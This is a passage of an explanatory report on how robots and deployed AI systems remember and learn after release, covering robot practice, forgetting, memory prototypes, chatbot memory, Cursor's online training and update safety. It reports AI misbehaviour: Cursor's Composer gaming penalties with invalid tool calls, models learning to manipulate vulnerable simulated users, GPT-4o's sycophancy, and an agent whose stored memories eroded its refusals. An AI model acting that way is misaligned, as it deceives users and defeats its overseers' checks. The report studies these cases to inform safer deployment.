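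| Robots | Hours of practice for each robot | Hours people spend on resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 17 |
| 4 | 9.3 | 17 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 17 |

A fleet would therefore save labour only if the robots could reset the scene and judge the outcome themselves. Amin and colleagues list the need for people to do both among the limits of their system.

The robot also learns less from each attempt as it improves. At 70% success, a thousand attempts produce 300 failures, but at 99% they produce only ten. Collecting 300 failures would then take 30,000 attempts, or 500 hours at a minute each, not counting resets. Practice can still make successful attempts faster, as it did with the T-shirts, but removing rare faults takes far longer than removing common ones.

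A robot gathers attempts more slowly in ordinary use than in deliberate practice. If the kitchen robot's owner needs the drawer ten times a day, a thousand pulls take 100 days. A hundred robots in a hundred homes would collect them in one day, and some companies already retrain on data from robots at work. Pooling the data can teach every robot to recognise a sticking drawer and try lifting it, but only ten of the thousand pulls would show how this owner's drawer behaves.

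### Learning a task from one demonstration

A robot could skip much of this practice if it could learn a task from its context, as language models do from a few worked examples. Two companies announced robot models with this ability in August 2026, but both models copy a demonstration and do not learn from their own attempts.

Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model with a 30-second context, which holds a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds and the robot's current observations. Across ten short tasks, such as opening a zipper or a jar, the model succeeded 59% of the time after one demonstration. Ten training steps on five minutes of data, about 50 demonstrations, raised the average to 83% and changed the weights by less than 0.15%. For its previous model, GEN-1, the company had used about an hour of robot data for each task. Generalist calls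 the success rates modest and says the skills learned in context are more brittle than those from fine-tuning.

The model in Skild AI's *Introducing S1* copies much longer tasks. It receives one video of a person doing a task, such as potting a plant or cooking a pancake, and then controls the robot for up to ten minutes. For the plant, the robot began moving 11 minutes after the recording started. On tasks it was not trained on, S1 completed 66% of the steps, compared with 9% for a version that received written instructions. Skild estimates that the written-instruction version would need about 380 demonstrations of a new task to match S1. With 2,000 demonstrations, that version completed 86% of the steps.

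The 66% is the success rate for individual steps, not whole tasks, because people stepped in after failures so that the robot could attempt every step. If a task had ten steps, each with a 66% chance of success and no retries, the robot would finish it without help less than 2% of the time. S1 often retries, so its real rate for whole tasks should be higher, but Skild's figure doesn't show how much higher. The 66% also isn't comparable to Generalist's 59%, which counts complete but very short tasks.

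Both companies tested their own models on tasks they had chosen. The trade site humanoid.guide noted that Generalist had presented no independent validation, and *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model* (Wessling, 2026) reported the one-video ability as the company's claim. Until outsiders test the models on new tasks, the results are better evidence that the approach works at all than of how well it works.

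A harness could save the plant video and load it again next month, using the demonstration as a kind of external memory for skills. Neither announcement reports such a test. The robot would also not improve with use, because the saved video would not change between attempts.

*VLRLA* (2026) addresses that gap by putting the robot's earlier attempts into the context, along with their rewards and a signal marking the end of each attempt. The weights stay fixed, so the attempts help only while they fit in the context. The paper reports that, in simulation and on real robots, this history could raise success, including on difficult tasks absent from training, and that keeping it updated was important. It claims only that the real-robot results "suggest" that rewards from earlier attempts influence later choices.

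### Whether robots forget earlier skills

A robot that learns the drawer and then the dishwasher in the same weights may lose the drawer. In May 2026, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, tested this with π0.5 on real arms. The model learned five tasks for one arm in sequence, with 500 demonstrations of each. The scores run from 0 to 100 and give partial credit, and the last three rows show results after all the training:

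| Training | Stack bowls | Hang cup | Press button | Fold towel | Push box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for each task | 100 | 97.5 | 100 | 52 | 85 | 86.9 |
| In sequence | 20 | 0 | 20 | 32 | 85 | 31.4 |
| In sequence, with replay | 100 | 95 | 100 | 96 | 95 | 97.2 |
| All tasks together | 97.5 | 95 | 33.3 | 92 | 95 | 82.6 |

Without replay, the robot could still push the box, which it had learned last, but could no longer hang the cup at all. On five two-arm tasks, the average was 38.3 without replay and 97.2 with it. Replay also did better than training on all the tasks together for the same number of steps, though in the single-arm test most of the lead came from one task, pressing the button.

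Replay required little storage and little extra training. The system stored a total of up to 100 old demonstrations, which take up less than a gigabyte at the dataset's average size. It drew 20% of its training batches from them, which increased the training steps for each new task by a quarter. Even ten demonstrations were enough to prevent forgetting on average. Drawing only 5% of the batches from the stored demonstrations caused heavy forgetting, while drawing 50% made the model worse at learning new tasks. The two-drawer controller showed the same trade-off between stability and plasticity.

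Replay alone was not enough. A policy outputs scaled numbers that software converts into movements, and the scale is normally based on the range of movements in the training data. If the scale changes with each task, the same number produces a different movement. Zhu and colleagues got the best results when they kept the first task's scale throughout.

They then alternated between one-armed and two-armed tasks for a total of ten. With the same 20% replay, learning a one-armed task damaged the two-armed skills, because the training also taught the unused arm to do nothing. Raising the replay share to 30% and favouring two-armed examples limited the average loss on earlier tasks to 2.7 points.

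These results qualify more optimistic findings from simulation. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that large pretrained models keep much of what they know even with very little replay. Zhu and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that this finding carries over to real robots. The simulated tasks resemble each other, the models may have seen some of them in pretraining, and earlier studies calculated the movement scale from all the tasks in advance, which a deployed robot could not do.

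A robot in a home would need to learn more than ten tasks. The store in this experiment has a fixed size, so each new task leaves less room for the others. By the hundredth task, it would hold one demonstration of each. The store could grow instead, in line with the proof that memory needs rise in proportion to the number of tasks.

The tasks also came with hundreds of human demonstrations, so the experiment does not show what happens when a robot learns them by practice. Zhu and colleagues cite simulation studies in which reinforcement learning from a model's own attempts caused less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. RECAP trains a specialist for each task and RL Token freezes the large model, so neither tests whether practising a new task makes a model forget earlier ones. A harder test would have one physical robot practise the drawer, dishwasher and laundry tasks in turn, with every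 skill in the same weights, and then try the drawer again.

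## Prototypes that join memory, learning and action

A robot could keep its drawer, dishwasher and laundry skills and still not know where its owner wants the cups. In 2025 and 2026, several groups built systems meant to remember, improve and act in one machine. Each report describes a single system that its own makers tested.

### A coding model that rewrites the control software

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboArchitect*, published on 30 October, left a robot policy's weights alone and had a coding model write the harness around it. The process has four steps:

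1. The first harness passes the policy's commands to the arm unchanged.
2. The robot runs a set of practice episodes while the software records every image, sensor reading and model output.
3. The coding model, Claude Opus 5, studies the recordings, works out why attempts failed and rewrites the harness.
4. The new harness runs the same practice episodes and replaces the old one only if it scores higher.

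The researchers repeated steps 2 to 4 up to five times, which took less than six hours of the coding model's time and cost less than $150 on average. They then scored the final harness on episodes that the coding model had never seen.

Many of the revisions improved the use of feedback. In one task, the arm pushed against a juice carton, and because the pictures hardly changed, the policy kept sending the same command until the carton tipped over. The revised harness compares the commanded movement with the actual movement and lifts the arm clear when the two keep differing. The kitchen robot could detect a stuck drawer in the same way.

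The harness also has a memory that persists across episodes, and the coding model selects its contents. In one setting, the harness recorded how far down an object the fingers had to close. Closing at 18% of a carrot's height lifted nothing, while closing at 45% lifted both the carrot and an eggplant.

All the tests ran in simulation. An account on the Czech site volny.centrum.cz gives the headline figures without mentioning this. The table shows five of the ten combinations of policy and benchmark, and the average of all ten:

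| Policy and benchmark | New scenes: policy alone | New scenes: with harness | New tasks: policy alone | New tasks: with harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA on SimplerEnv WidowX | 0% | 87.5% | 0% | 66.7% |
| X-VLA on VLABench | 7.3% | 52.6% | 1.2% | 72.5% |
| SmolVLA on RoboCerebra | 20.0% | 49.3% | 26.0% | 80.0% |
| π0.5 on LIBERO-Pro | 8.0% | 24.0% | 0% | 2.5% |
| RLDX-1 on RoboCasa-365 | 27.9% | 27.8% | 73.5% | 77.5% |
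| **Average of all ten** | **9.7%** | **43.3%** | **12.7%** | **40.2%** |

The VLABench scores include partial credit. The averages start low partly because Wu and colleagues chose difficult conditions, such as benchmarks a policy had never trained on or scenes with the objects swapped around. In the first setting, X-VLA commanded an open gripper at every step, so the harness learned to ignore it and control the arm with its own code. The same happened on VLABench. Without these two settings, the average rises from about 11% to 37% on new scenes and from 16% to 33% on new tasks. The gains were much smaller for policies that were already competent. A single harness for several robots raised the average of fine-tuned policies only from 45.9% to 47.0%.

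The coding model made all its revisions before the final test. During the test, only the memory could change, and it started empty. Wu and colleagues found that over 90% of memory reads returned a stored entry, but that figure doesn't measure how much the entries helped the robot succeed. Their experiment is good evidence that a coding model can improve a robot's software between rounds of practice, but much weaker evidence that the robot keeps improving in use.

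### Stored movements that adapt to new positions

*Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (Singh, Pancholi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns while it works. Skylark Labs designed it with university partners for dangerous jobs such as handling explosives. Its networks stay frozen, and it stores everything it learns after deployment in "competence capsules" on the robot.

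A capsule holds a movement that worked, the positions of key points on the object, and a code that describes the situation. To reuse a movement, the robot looks for the transformation T that best lines up the old points with the ones it now detects:

T = the transformation that minimises [distance between T(old points) and current points + λ × complexity of T]

The second term favours simple transformations, usually a shift and a rotation. If the robot has learned to pull one drawer and the next is 20 cm lower, T shifts the whole stored movement down by 20 cm. Before moving, the robot checks for collisions and positions it can't reach. A task with three skills needs only about three calls to the part that generates movements, because a large network doesn't have to produce each command. The motor controllers correct the arm throughout.

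The robot adds a new capsule when three conditions hold:

- The frozen policy is unsure what to do.
- The situation is near the edge of what an existing capsule covers.
- Force, contact and other sensor readings confirm that every phase of the movement succeeded.

The next movement can start from the new capsule, which extends the range of situations the robot can handle. This requires no human label and no training. But the robot learns only from successes, so if it never opens the sticking drawer, it has nothing to store, and someone has to demonstrate the movement.

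Singh and colleagues tested the system on an arm, a four-legged robot, a humanoid, a drone and an off-road vehicle. They measured success before and after the robots had added capsules during a series of altered tasks:

| What they scored | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Single skills | 74.0% | 87.9% |
| Whole tasks, each with two to four skills | 65.8% | 68.0% |
| Missions, each with three to six skills | 70.3% | 80.5% |

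These figures are hard to reconcile. If a task needed three independent skills, increasing the success rate per skill from 74.0% to 87.9% would raise the task's success rate from 41% to 68%, a gain of 27 points, but the measured gain was 2.2 points. The robots also did better on missions than on shorter tasks. The researchers warn that the three measures use different units and cannot be combined, and they do not report the number of mission trials or the rules for retrying.

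The result for whole tasks matters most to an owner, but it is also the least certain. The drone and the vehicle gained 2.4 and 1.8 percentage points, but each had 90 scored trials, which gives a standard error of about 5 points. All five robots improved, so the effect is probably positive. The experiment did not test each robot with storage switched off, which would show whether the new capsules caused the gain.

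The comparison with other ways of adapting is also uncertain, because part of CFAM's 18-point lead over π0 with a LoRA adapter comes from a drop in the adapted π0's success rate. After the same altered tasks, it succeeded in 52.6% of arm tasks, down from 59.2% before.

Keeping each experience in its own capsule seems to limit forgetting. In a sequence of five simulated environments, performance on earlier environments fell by an average of 0.5 points, compared with 11.4 points for LoRA. Singh and colleagues did not repeat this test on the physical robots.

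### Memory of the world and memory of skills

The kitchen robot can't work out where the cups go from stored movements alone. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* distinguishes world-state memory, which tracks things like furniture that has moved, from skill memory, which holds reusable behaviours. Capsules are mainly skill memory, while other prototypes focus on the state of the world.

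*RoboMemory* (Lei, Cai and colleagues, 2025) combines spatial memory (where things are), temporal memory (the order of events), episodic memory (particular past experiences) and semantic memory (general knowledge). The system stores its spatial memory as a graph of objects and their relations, which it can update when something moves. A planner uses the memories to choose the next step, and a critic module helps it change the plan as the task unfolds.

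RoboMemory, running on the language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, raised the average success rate on the benchmark EmbodiedBench by 26.5% over a strong baseline and also beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Lei and colleagues report that in real-world trials, performance kept improving as the robot repeated tasks. That is closer to the kitchen example than most experiments on robot memory, but the robot did not necessarily move better, because a robot that remembers which cupboard holds the cups can finish sooner with the same grasp.

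AgiBot's *Learning to Live*, which used a day of recorded robot video, adds a way to build skills. Its system, LIFE, turns problem-solving methods that worked into reusable tools. These tools worked unchanged on new episodes and on other robots' memories. The step that selects what to remember also kept more useful evidence than storing the same amount of video at regular intervals. But LIFE used the tools only to answer questions about the recordings. AgiBot's researchers describe bringing perception, memory and autonomous action closer together as future work.

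### The systems compared

The four systems have different gaps:

| | RoboArchitect | CFAM | RoboMemory | LIFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What persists | Control code and a memory of things like grasp depths | Successful movements and the situations they suit | Four kinds of memory, including a map of objects | Selected events and reusable tools |
| What can change | Code between practice rounds, memory during use | The store of movements | The memories | The memories and tools |
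| How fast feedback returns | At every control step, and after each practice round for the code | At every control step, with a success check after each movement | While the plan is running | No physical feedback |
| Who judges success | The simulator for the code, and the harness's own checks for its memory | Sensors on the robot | A critic module during the task | The researchers' question-answering tests |
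| How long the test ran | Up to five practice rounds, all simulated | 544 altered trials in each of three runs, partly simulated | Repeated tasks on a benchmark and a real robot | 24 hours of recorded video |
| Independent repetition | None known | None known | None known | None known |

CFAM comes closest to combining all three abilities, because it stores experience on real robots and uses it in later movements. But its makers have not tested it over long deployments or measured how quickly it writes a capsule on the robot's own computer. RoboArchitect has the clearest before-and-after comparison, but it includes no tests on physical robots.

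### What the combination adds

A robot that acts can produce its own experience and check the result, unlike a notepad or a recorded video. For example, a robot grasping a carrot detects through feedback that its first grip failed, stores the depth that worked in memory, and starts the next grasp from that depth.

Memory saves more attempts as the number of objects grows. Suppose a robot can close its fingers at five depths, only one of which works, and the same depth works for every cup. If it tries the depths in random order without repeats, it needs three attempts on average. A robot with feedback but no memory would need about 60 attempts for 20 cups. One that remembers the first success would need about 22, three for the first cup and one for each of the others. Memory also reduces the risk of breaking something, because fewer attempts fail.

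The experiments barely test this extra benefit. To measure it, researchers would have to switch memory, learning and feedback on and off separately, which gives eight combinations. The closest published comparison is a simulated test in which Singh and colleagues removed parts of their system. Adapting movements to new positions raised success by 4.8 points, and the store without this ability raised it by 9.9. Together they added 16.1 points, 1.4 more than the sum of the two. That difference could be chance, since results for a single group of tasks typically varied by 1 to 2 points between runs. The robot also couldn't add capsules during the test, so the results don't measure what learning during use contributes.

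### New ways to fail

Once a robot stores its own results, a mistake in judging success can affect later attempts. Let p be the robot's true success rate, f the share of failures that its check wrongly accepts, and d the share of successes that it recognises. The share of stored movements that are wrong is

(1 − p) × f / [(1 − p) × f + p × d]

If the check accepts 5% of failures and 90% of successes, about 0.6% of the movements stored in capsules are wrong when the robot succeeds 90% of the time, and 11% are wrong when it succeeds 30% of the time. CFAM adds capsules only when the policy is unsure, which is probably when the robot succeeds least often. Singh and colleagues have not measured how often their check accepts a failure, and they acknowledge that the robot can reuse a wrong capsule.

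Random errors may correct themselves, because a bad movement will probably fail the check next time and lose its place in the store. Systematic errors are worse. Suppose the sensors can confirm that a cup is standing firmly but not that it is on the right shelf. A movement that puts the cup on the wrong shelf would then pass the check every time, and each pass would increase the robot's confidence in it. False alarms can also do harm. In one simulated task, an earlier RoboArchitect harness misread a picture as showing an empty gripper and put down the drink it was holding. The revised version used depth readings below the fingertips instead.

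The parts can also work against each other. In another simulated test, a policy had already opened a drawer when the harness took over and pushed it shut. The coding model fixed this by leaving the policy in control once it had reached its target. In a third case, a policy pushed a toaster-oven door too gently to close it, so the revised harness increased the size of the movements. Larger movements raised the score in simulation but might break the hinge on a real oven, and a test that rewards only a closed door would not penalize the damage.

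Some of what a robot learns may be true only where it learned it. In the RoboCerebra benchmark, the simulator resets the scene every 150 steps. The harness stored this interval and used it to finish placing objects before the next reset. This memory was correct and improved control in the benchmark, but it would be useless in a kitchen.

Like software agents' notes, a robot's memories can also go out of date. *When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, points out that objects move and doors open or close, so a robot must keep deciding which observations to refresh or overwrite. A software agent with an old note may give a wrong answer, but a robot may reach into a shelf that now holds glasses. When Yin and colleagues replaced evidence in their policy's video history with footage from another run, the policy switched to the target in the new footage, showing that a false memory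 can directly change a movement.

One safeguard is to keep memories from controlling the motors. The robot assistant PHILIA, described in *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026), stores long-term memories as text files that people can read and edit. Its agent treats a retrieved memory as background and checks it against current observations, the robot's abilities and safety limits before sending the robot a request. This should help with a note about the cups, but it is less suited to a stored movement, which is useful because it records the hand's exact path.

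Limited storage can also make a robot lose movements it rarely uses. CFAM merges similar capsules and gradually lowers the standing of unused ones until it deletes them. If a capsule lost 1% of its standing each day and CFAM deleted it at 10%, an unused movement would disappear after about 230 days. At that rate, a robot that learned in December to open the drawer holding the Christmas dishes would have to learn the movement again the following year.

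## What memory and learning look like in software people use

None of the robot prototypes has a long record of use, but OpenAI's ChatGPT has stored notes about its users since April 2024. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini now have memory features too. All three work by adding stored information to the model's context, and none of the companies describes weights that change for a single user. A few products update their weights from live use, but each update reaches all users at once.

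### Memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

ChatGPT's first memory was a list of notes that it wrote during conversations, usually when the user asked. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced the current version in June 2026, explains that these notes went stale. A user who mentioned a trip to Singapore could still get recommendations for Singapore restaurants after flying home. In April 2025, OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that reviews many past chats and rewrites the memory. The 2026 version no longer needs the list. Once the trip is over, it can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

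OpenAI tested the 2025 and 2026 systems on prompts that require information about the user. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the results:

| What OpenAI measured | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of facts | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Long-term accuracy | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The tests score the system's answer, whereas many memory tests check only whether it can access stored information. The 2026 system failed more than one in six recall tests and more than one in four preference tests. OpenAI wrote the tests, and they do not measure whether people get more done.

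Claude used to summarise a user's chats every 24 hours, but it now saves individual topics during the chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. If a deadline moves in the morning, a conversation in the afternoon can use the new date. On paid plans, Claude can also search old chats for details that it did not save. By default it does not store sensitive topics such as health or religion, and it refuses to store some information, such as government ID numbers, even if the user asks.

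Gemini generates "personalised insights" from past chats, which may include sensitive information, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Google deletes saved chats after 18 months unless the user chooses another period. An optional feature, Personal Intelligence, lets Gemini draw on Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube history and other Google services.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
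|---|---|---|---|
| What it keeps | A broad summary of past chats, or a list of saved memories | Short files, one for each topic | Insights from past chats, and instructions the user saved |
| How it reaches the context | ChatGPT looks for relevant details when they are likely to improve the answer | Saved topics carry over to new conversations, and Claude can search old chats | Gemini refers to past chats and any connected apps |
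| What the user can see | A high-level summary, and sources below some answers | Every topic file | A memory summary |
| What the user must delete to remove a fact | The memory, the original chat, and any file or app link that contains it | The topic file, and the chat if Claude can still search it | Every chat that mentions it, and the link to any app that contains it |

Deleting a fact takes several steps because it can exist in several places. Deleting a chat in Claude does not delete the topics that came from it. For facts that came from a connected app, Google tells users to both delete the chats and disconnect the app, because Gemini could otherwise find the facts again in whichever one remains. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the memory summary users can view may omit details, and that the sources listed for an answer may not include everything that shaped it.

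### Agents that keep files between sessions

Coding agents work on the same project for weeks, so forgetting its conventions between sessions would waste much of their time. In Claude Code, the programmer writes files of instructions, and Claude writes its own notes on corrections and preferences. According to Anthropic, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of Claude's notes at the start of every session. At about four characters a token, 25 kilobytes is roughly 6,000 tokens, which cost 2.4 cents as input to Claude Opus 5.5. Notes past the limit don't load automatically, so an agent that only adds notes eventually stops benefiting from the later ones.

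By default, OpenAI's coding agent Codex waits until a session has been idle for six hours before it writes notes, according to Vaughan (2026) in *Dreaming V3 and the Codex CLI Memory Stack*. It then extracts useful points, removes passwords and other secrets, and has a second agent merge the result with older notes. The notes are unencrypted text files on the programmer's computer. An additional feature, Chronicle, builds memories from what appears on the screen, and OpenAI's *Chronicle* warns that other programs can read these files.

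Both companies tell users not to rely on the notes for important rules. Anthropic describes them as context, "not enforced configuration". OpenAI's *Memories* advises programmers to put mandatory rules in a separate instruction file or the project's documentation. A note such as "never delete the production database" makes deletion less likely, but only a permission setting outside the model can prevent it.

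Personal agents, whose tasks range from budgets to travel bookings, also keep files. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a single memory shared by Claude's chats and Cowork, an agent that does office tasks. If a user explains in chat how their team defines its metrics, later Cowork reports can use the same definitions. Google's agent, Tasks in Gemini, saves text files and code on a remote computer and reuses them in later tasks. Users can clear both in the settings.

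These features are persistent memory in daily use, and OpenAI cites hundreds of millions of users. None of the companies has published how much these notes help. Outside tests such as Continual Learning Bench suggest that notes help on some tasks and hurt on others.

### Weights that change with live use

Recommender systems have learned from live use for much longer than chatbots have. A simple recommender keeps a short row of numbers for each user and each item, multiplies the two rows number by number, and adds the results to predict whether the user will click. Every click or skip is a new training example. In *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014), Facebook's engineers reported that training daily instead of weekly cut their model's prediction error by about 1%. In 2022, ByteDance, TikTok's developer, described Monolith, a faster system that sends updated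 rows to its servers every few minutes and updates the neural network shared by all users about once a day.

Recommenders therefore learn for one user and for all users at the same time. A user's row might take 256 bytes, so a company can store one for everybody. The task is also narrow. Users don't need a click model to remember last winter's fashions, so it is a better example of online learning than of continual learning.

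Cursor, a code editor, is the clearest case among products built on language models. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (September 2025), the company explained how it trains the model on whether programmers accept the suggestions. Its example gives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

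0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to stay silent when the chance of acceptance is below 25%.

This kind of reinforcement learning works best with data from the version being trained, so Cursor has to release each version before it can train the next. Releasing a version and collecting enough data took 1.5 to 2 hours. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28% larger share of them. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, and the main benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions.

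In March 2026, Cursor described a similar process for Composer, its coding agent, with a new version as often as every five hours. In live comparisons, Composer's edits stayed in the code about 2% more often and users sent about 3% fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor also reported that Composer had learned to avoid penalties by making invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the company had been discarding attempts that contained such calls. Cursor fixed this by counting those attempts as failures.

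Both Cursor models learn from all their users' feedback, and each update goes to all users. If one programmer always rejects a certain style of suggestion, those rejections become a tiny part of the training data, and that programmer's next suggestion still comes from the same weights as everyone else's. Chatbots also learn from many users' data and share the updates, but more slowly. OpenAI may train future models on chats from personal accounts unless the user opts out, and Google trains on saved chats while its "Keep activity" setting is on.

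| | Changes for one user | Changes for all users |
|---|---|---|
| **In text outside the model** | Chatbot memory, coding agents' notes | Shared instructions that the company writes |
| **In the weights** | A recommender's row for each user | Cursor's Tab and Composer, retrained chatbots |

### Why companies keep one set of weights

Storing separate weights for each user would cost little. A rank-16 adapter on 144 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, about the right size for a model with 8 billion weights, has 19 million numbers and takes up 38 megabytes. Adapters for 100 million users would take up 3.8 petabytes, which a large company can easily afford.

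Training an adapter for each user is much harder to afford. In Fallah and colleagues' prototype, one data-centre processor trained the adapter while another ran the model. If a training step takes five seconds, ten steps a day for each of 100 million users would occupy about 58,000 processors around the clock. The leading chatbots use much larger models than the prototype did. Even text memory was expensive enough that OpenAI cut the computing power for dreaming to about a fifth before offering it to free users.

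A single user also provides little data. Cursor's Tab model handles about 33 million requests in two hours. A programmer making 1,000 requests a day would take 91 years to produce that many. Cursor may not need them all, but the gap explains why learning for one user mostly happens in notes, where a single correction can be enough.

Privacy is another reason to store memories as notes instead of training them into a model's weights. A company can delete a note, and OpenAI schedules memories from past chats for deletion within 30 days after a user turns the feature off. There is no comparable way to remove one conversation from trained weights. If users share the same weights, the model could also repeat one user's details to another. Giving each user a separate adapter would prevent that leak, but it would not solve the problem of removing a single conversation.

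User feedback can also teach a model the wrong thing. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users, and some models learned to manipulate the users to get it. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models could learn to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with the rest, so an average over all users would hide the problem.

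Finally, a released model's benchmark results, the results of testers' attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, and any approval from an outside body apply only to one exact set of weights, which any ordinary update changes. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Cell Learning* that the main drawback of continual learning in a deployed model is this "loss of certification", rather than GPU time. If a hundred million people each had a personal adapter, there would be a hundred million untested models.

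### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic. Krishnamurthy defines sycophancy as a bias toward excessive agreement with the user and attributes it to training on people's preferences. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

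Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose training scores an answer as

total reward = main reward + λ × thumbs reward

where λ is the weight on the thumbs. A frank answer earns 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 from the thumbs, while a flattering one earns 0.5 and 0.9. The frank answer wins as long as λ is below 0.6, and above that the flattering one wins. Users' opinions of the two answers have not changed, so a small increase in λ can reverse what the model learns.

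OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good before release, and people seemed to like the new model in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. The release finished on Friday, 25 April. On Sunday night the company changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

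This was an ordinary central update that people monitored for days. A product that released a new version every five hours, each trained on users' reactions to the one before, would have released 14 more between Friday and Monday. OpenAI also found that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased it generally.

### How safety drifts as systems change

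An agent's safety can also change while its weights stay fixed. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues gave a coding agent memories of its own past work. Its rate of refusing harmful coding requests fell from about 99% to about 54%, and its rate of successfully carrying them out rose from under 1% to about 21%. The agent seems to have learned from its memories of completed tasks to complete whatever came next. In the same study, several models became less likely to refuse harmful requests after training on data they had generated.

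Retraining a model on a narrow task can also change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On a set of selected questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. A company that tested only the new coding skill would have missed this change.

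Updates can make a model safer. In the experiment by Fallah and colleagues, the adaptive attacker cut the rate at which the original model followed its rules from 54.3% to 27.2%, and the best method of training on the attacks more than made up the loss. The training data rewarded rule-following directly, whereas clicks and thumbs-up reward whatever users like.

### Ways to keep a changing system safe

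Staged release gives an update to a small group first. It is good at catching frequent faults. If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, the chance of at least one case in n conversations is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

or 63% for 10,000 conversations and 99.3% for 50,000. But someone also has to recognise the fault. The GPT-4o trial exposed plenty of people to a sycophantic model, and they liked it. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat behaviour problems as a reason to stop a release, even when its measurements looked good, and would add sycophancy tests.

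Rollback is well proven for central updates because the company only has to restore one old file, but it also discards every useful lesson since that version. Personal memory has no single file to restore, and a harmful lesson may have spread to several notes. Shao and colleagues tried the milder remedy of telling their agent to treat its memories as references, not rules. Refusals rose from about 54% to about 67%, still far below the original 99%.

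Liu and colleagues propose keeping every update inside a range that leaves the certified file recoverable. Many companies release models with each weight rounded to one of 16 values, so that it takes up only 4 bits. Suppose a stored weight is 0.10 and its neighbours are 0 and 0.20. Any number between 0.05 and 0.15 rounds back to 0.10, so training can move the weight within that gap without changing the released file. The method computes

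weight in use = stored weight + M × tanh(u)

where u is what training changes and M is the largest permitted movement. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, no amount of training can push the weight out of its gap. The update is a separate file, and removing it restores the original model exactly.

On ten compressed models, the method wrote 83% to 99% of a set of real facts into the gaps. When Liu and colleagues taught a model with 8 billion weights six tasks in sequence and replayed old material, the model kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned on each earlier task. But it learned less and less from new tasks, and in one run its score on new material fell from 0.761 to 0.376. Liu and colleagues estimate that the gaps can hold only two to three and a half times as much as the first update writes. Rounding the updated weights again frees up space, but it creates a new file that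 needs new tests.

Staying within the range does not guarantee good behaviour. The updated model gives different answers from the certified one, and Liu and colleagues say that the certified model's validation does not carry over to it. In one experiment, a failed update stayed entirely within the permitted range and still left the model useless. In the full six-task sequence, scores fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points on three of four general tests, and by 13.7 on the fourth, which tests everyday common sense. The method does provide a reliable way back to the tested model, which could matter even more for a robot than for a chatbot, but each update still needs to be tested before people use it.

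## What machines at work in the world show

As with Cursor's models, robots in paid service mostly improve when engineers collect data from many machines, retrain a shared model and send the new version to all of them. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* (2026) found that robots that mainly have to get around, such as delivery robots and warehouse carriers, already work commercially, but robots for most industrial and household tasks do not yet.

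### Robotaxis

Alphabet's Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid driverless rides a week in 15 US cities, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*. The driving software gets direct feedback because it controls the steering and brakes itself and receives sensor readings throughout the ride. The cars' lasting memory of the streets is mostly a map that the company prepares in advance. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the safety record comes only from such pre-mapped urban roads.

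By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, or about 3 instead of 58. The human benchmark excludes freeways. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes over about 50 million earlier miles, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's rate was higher than human drivers'.

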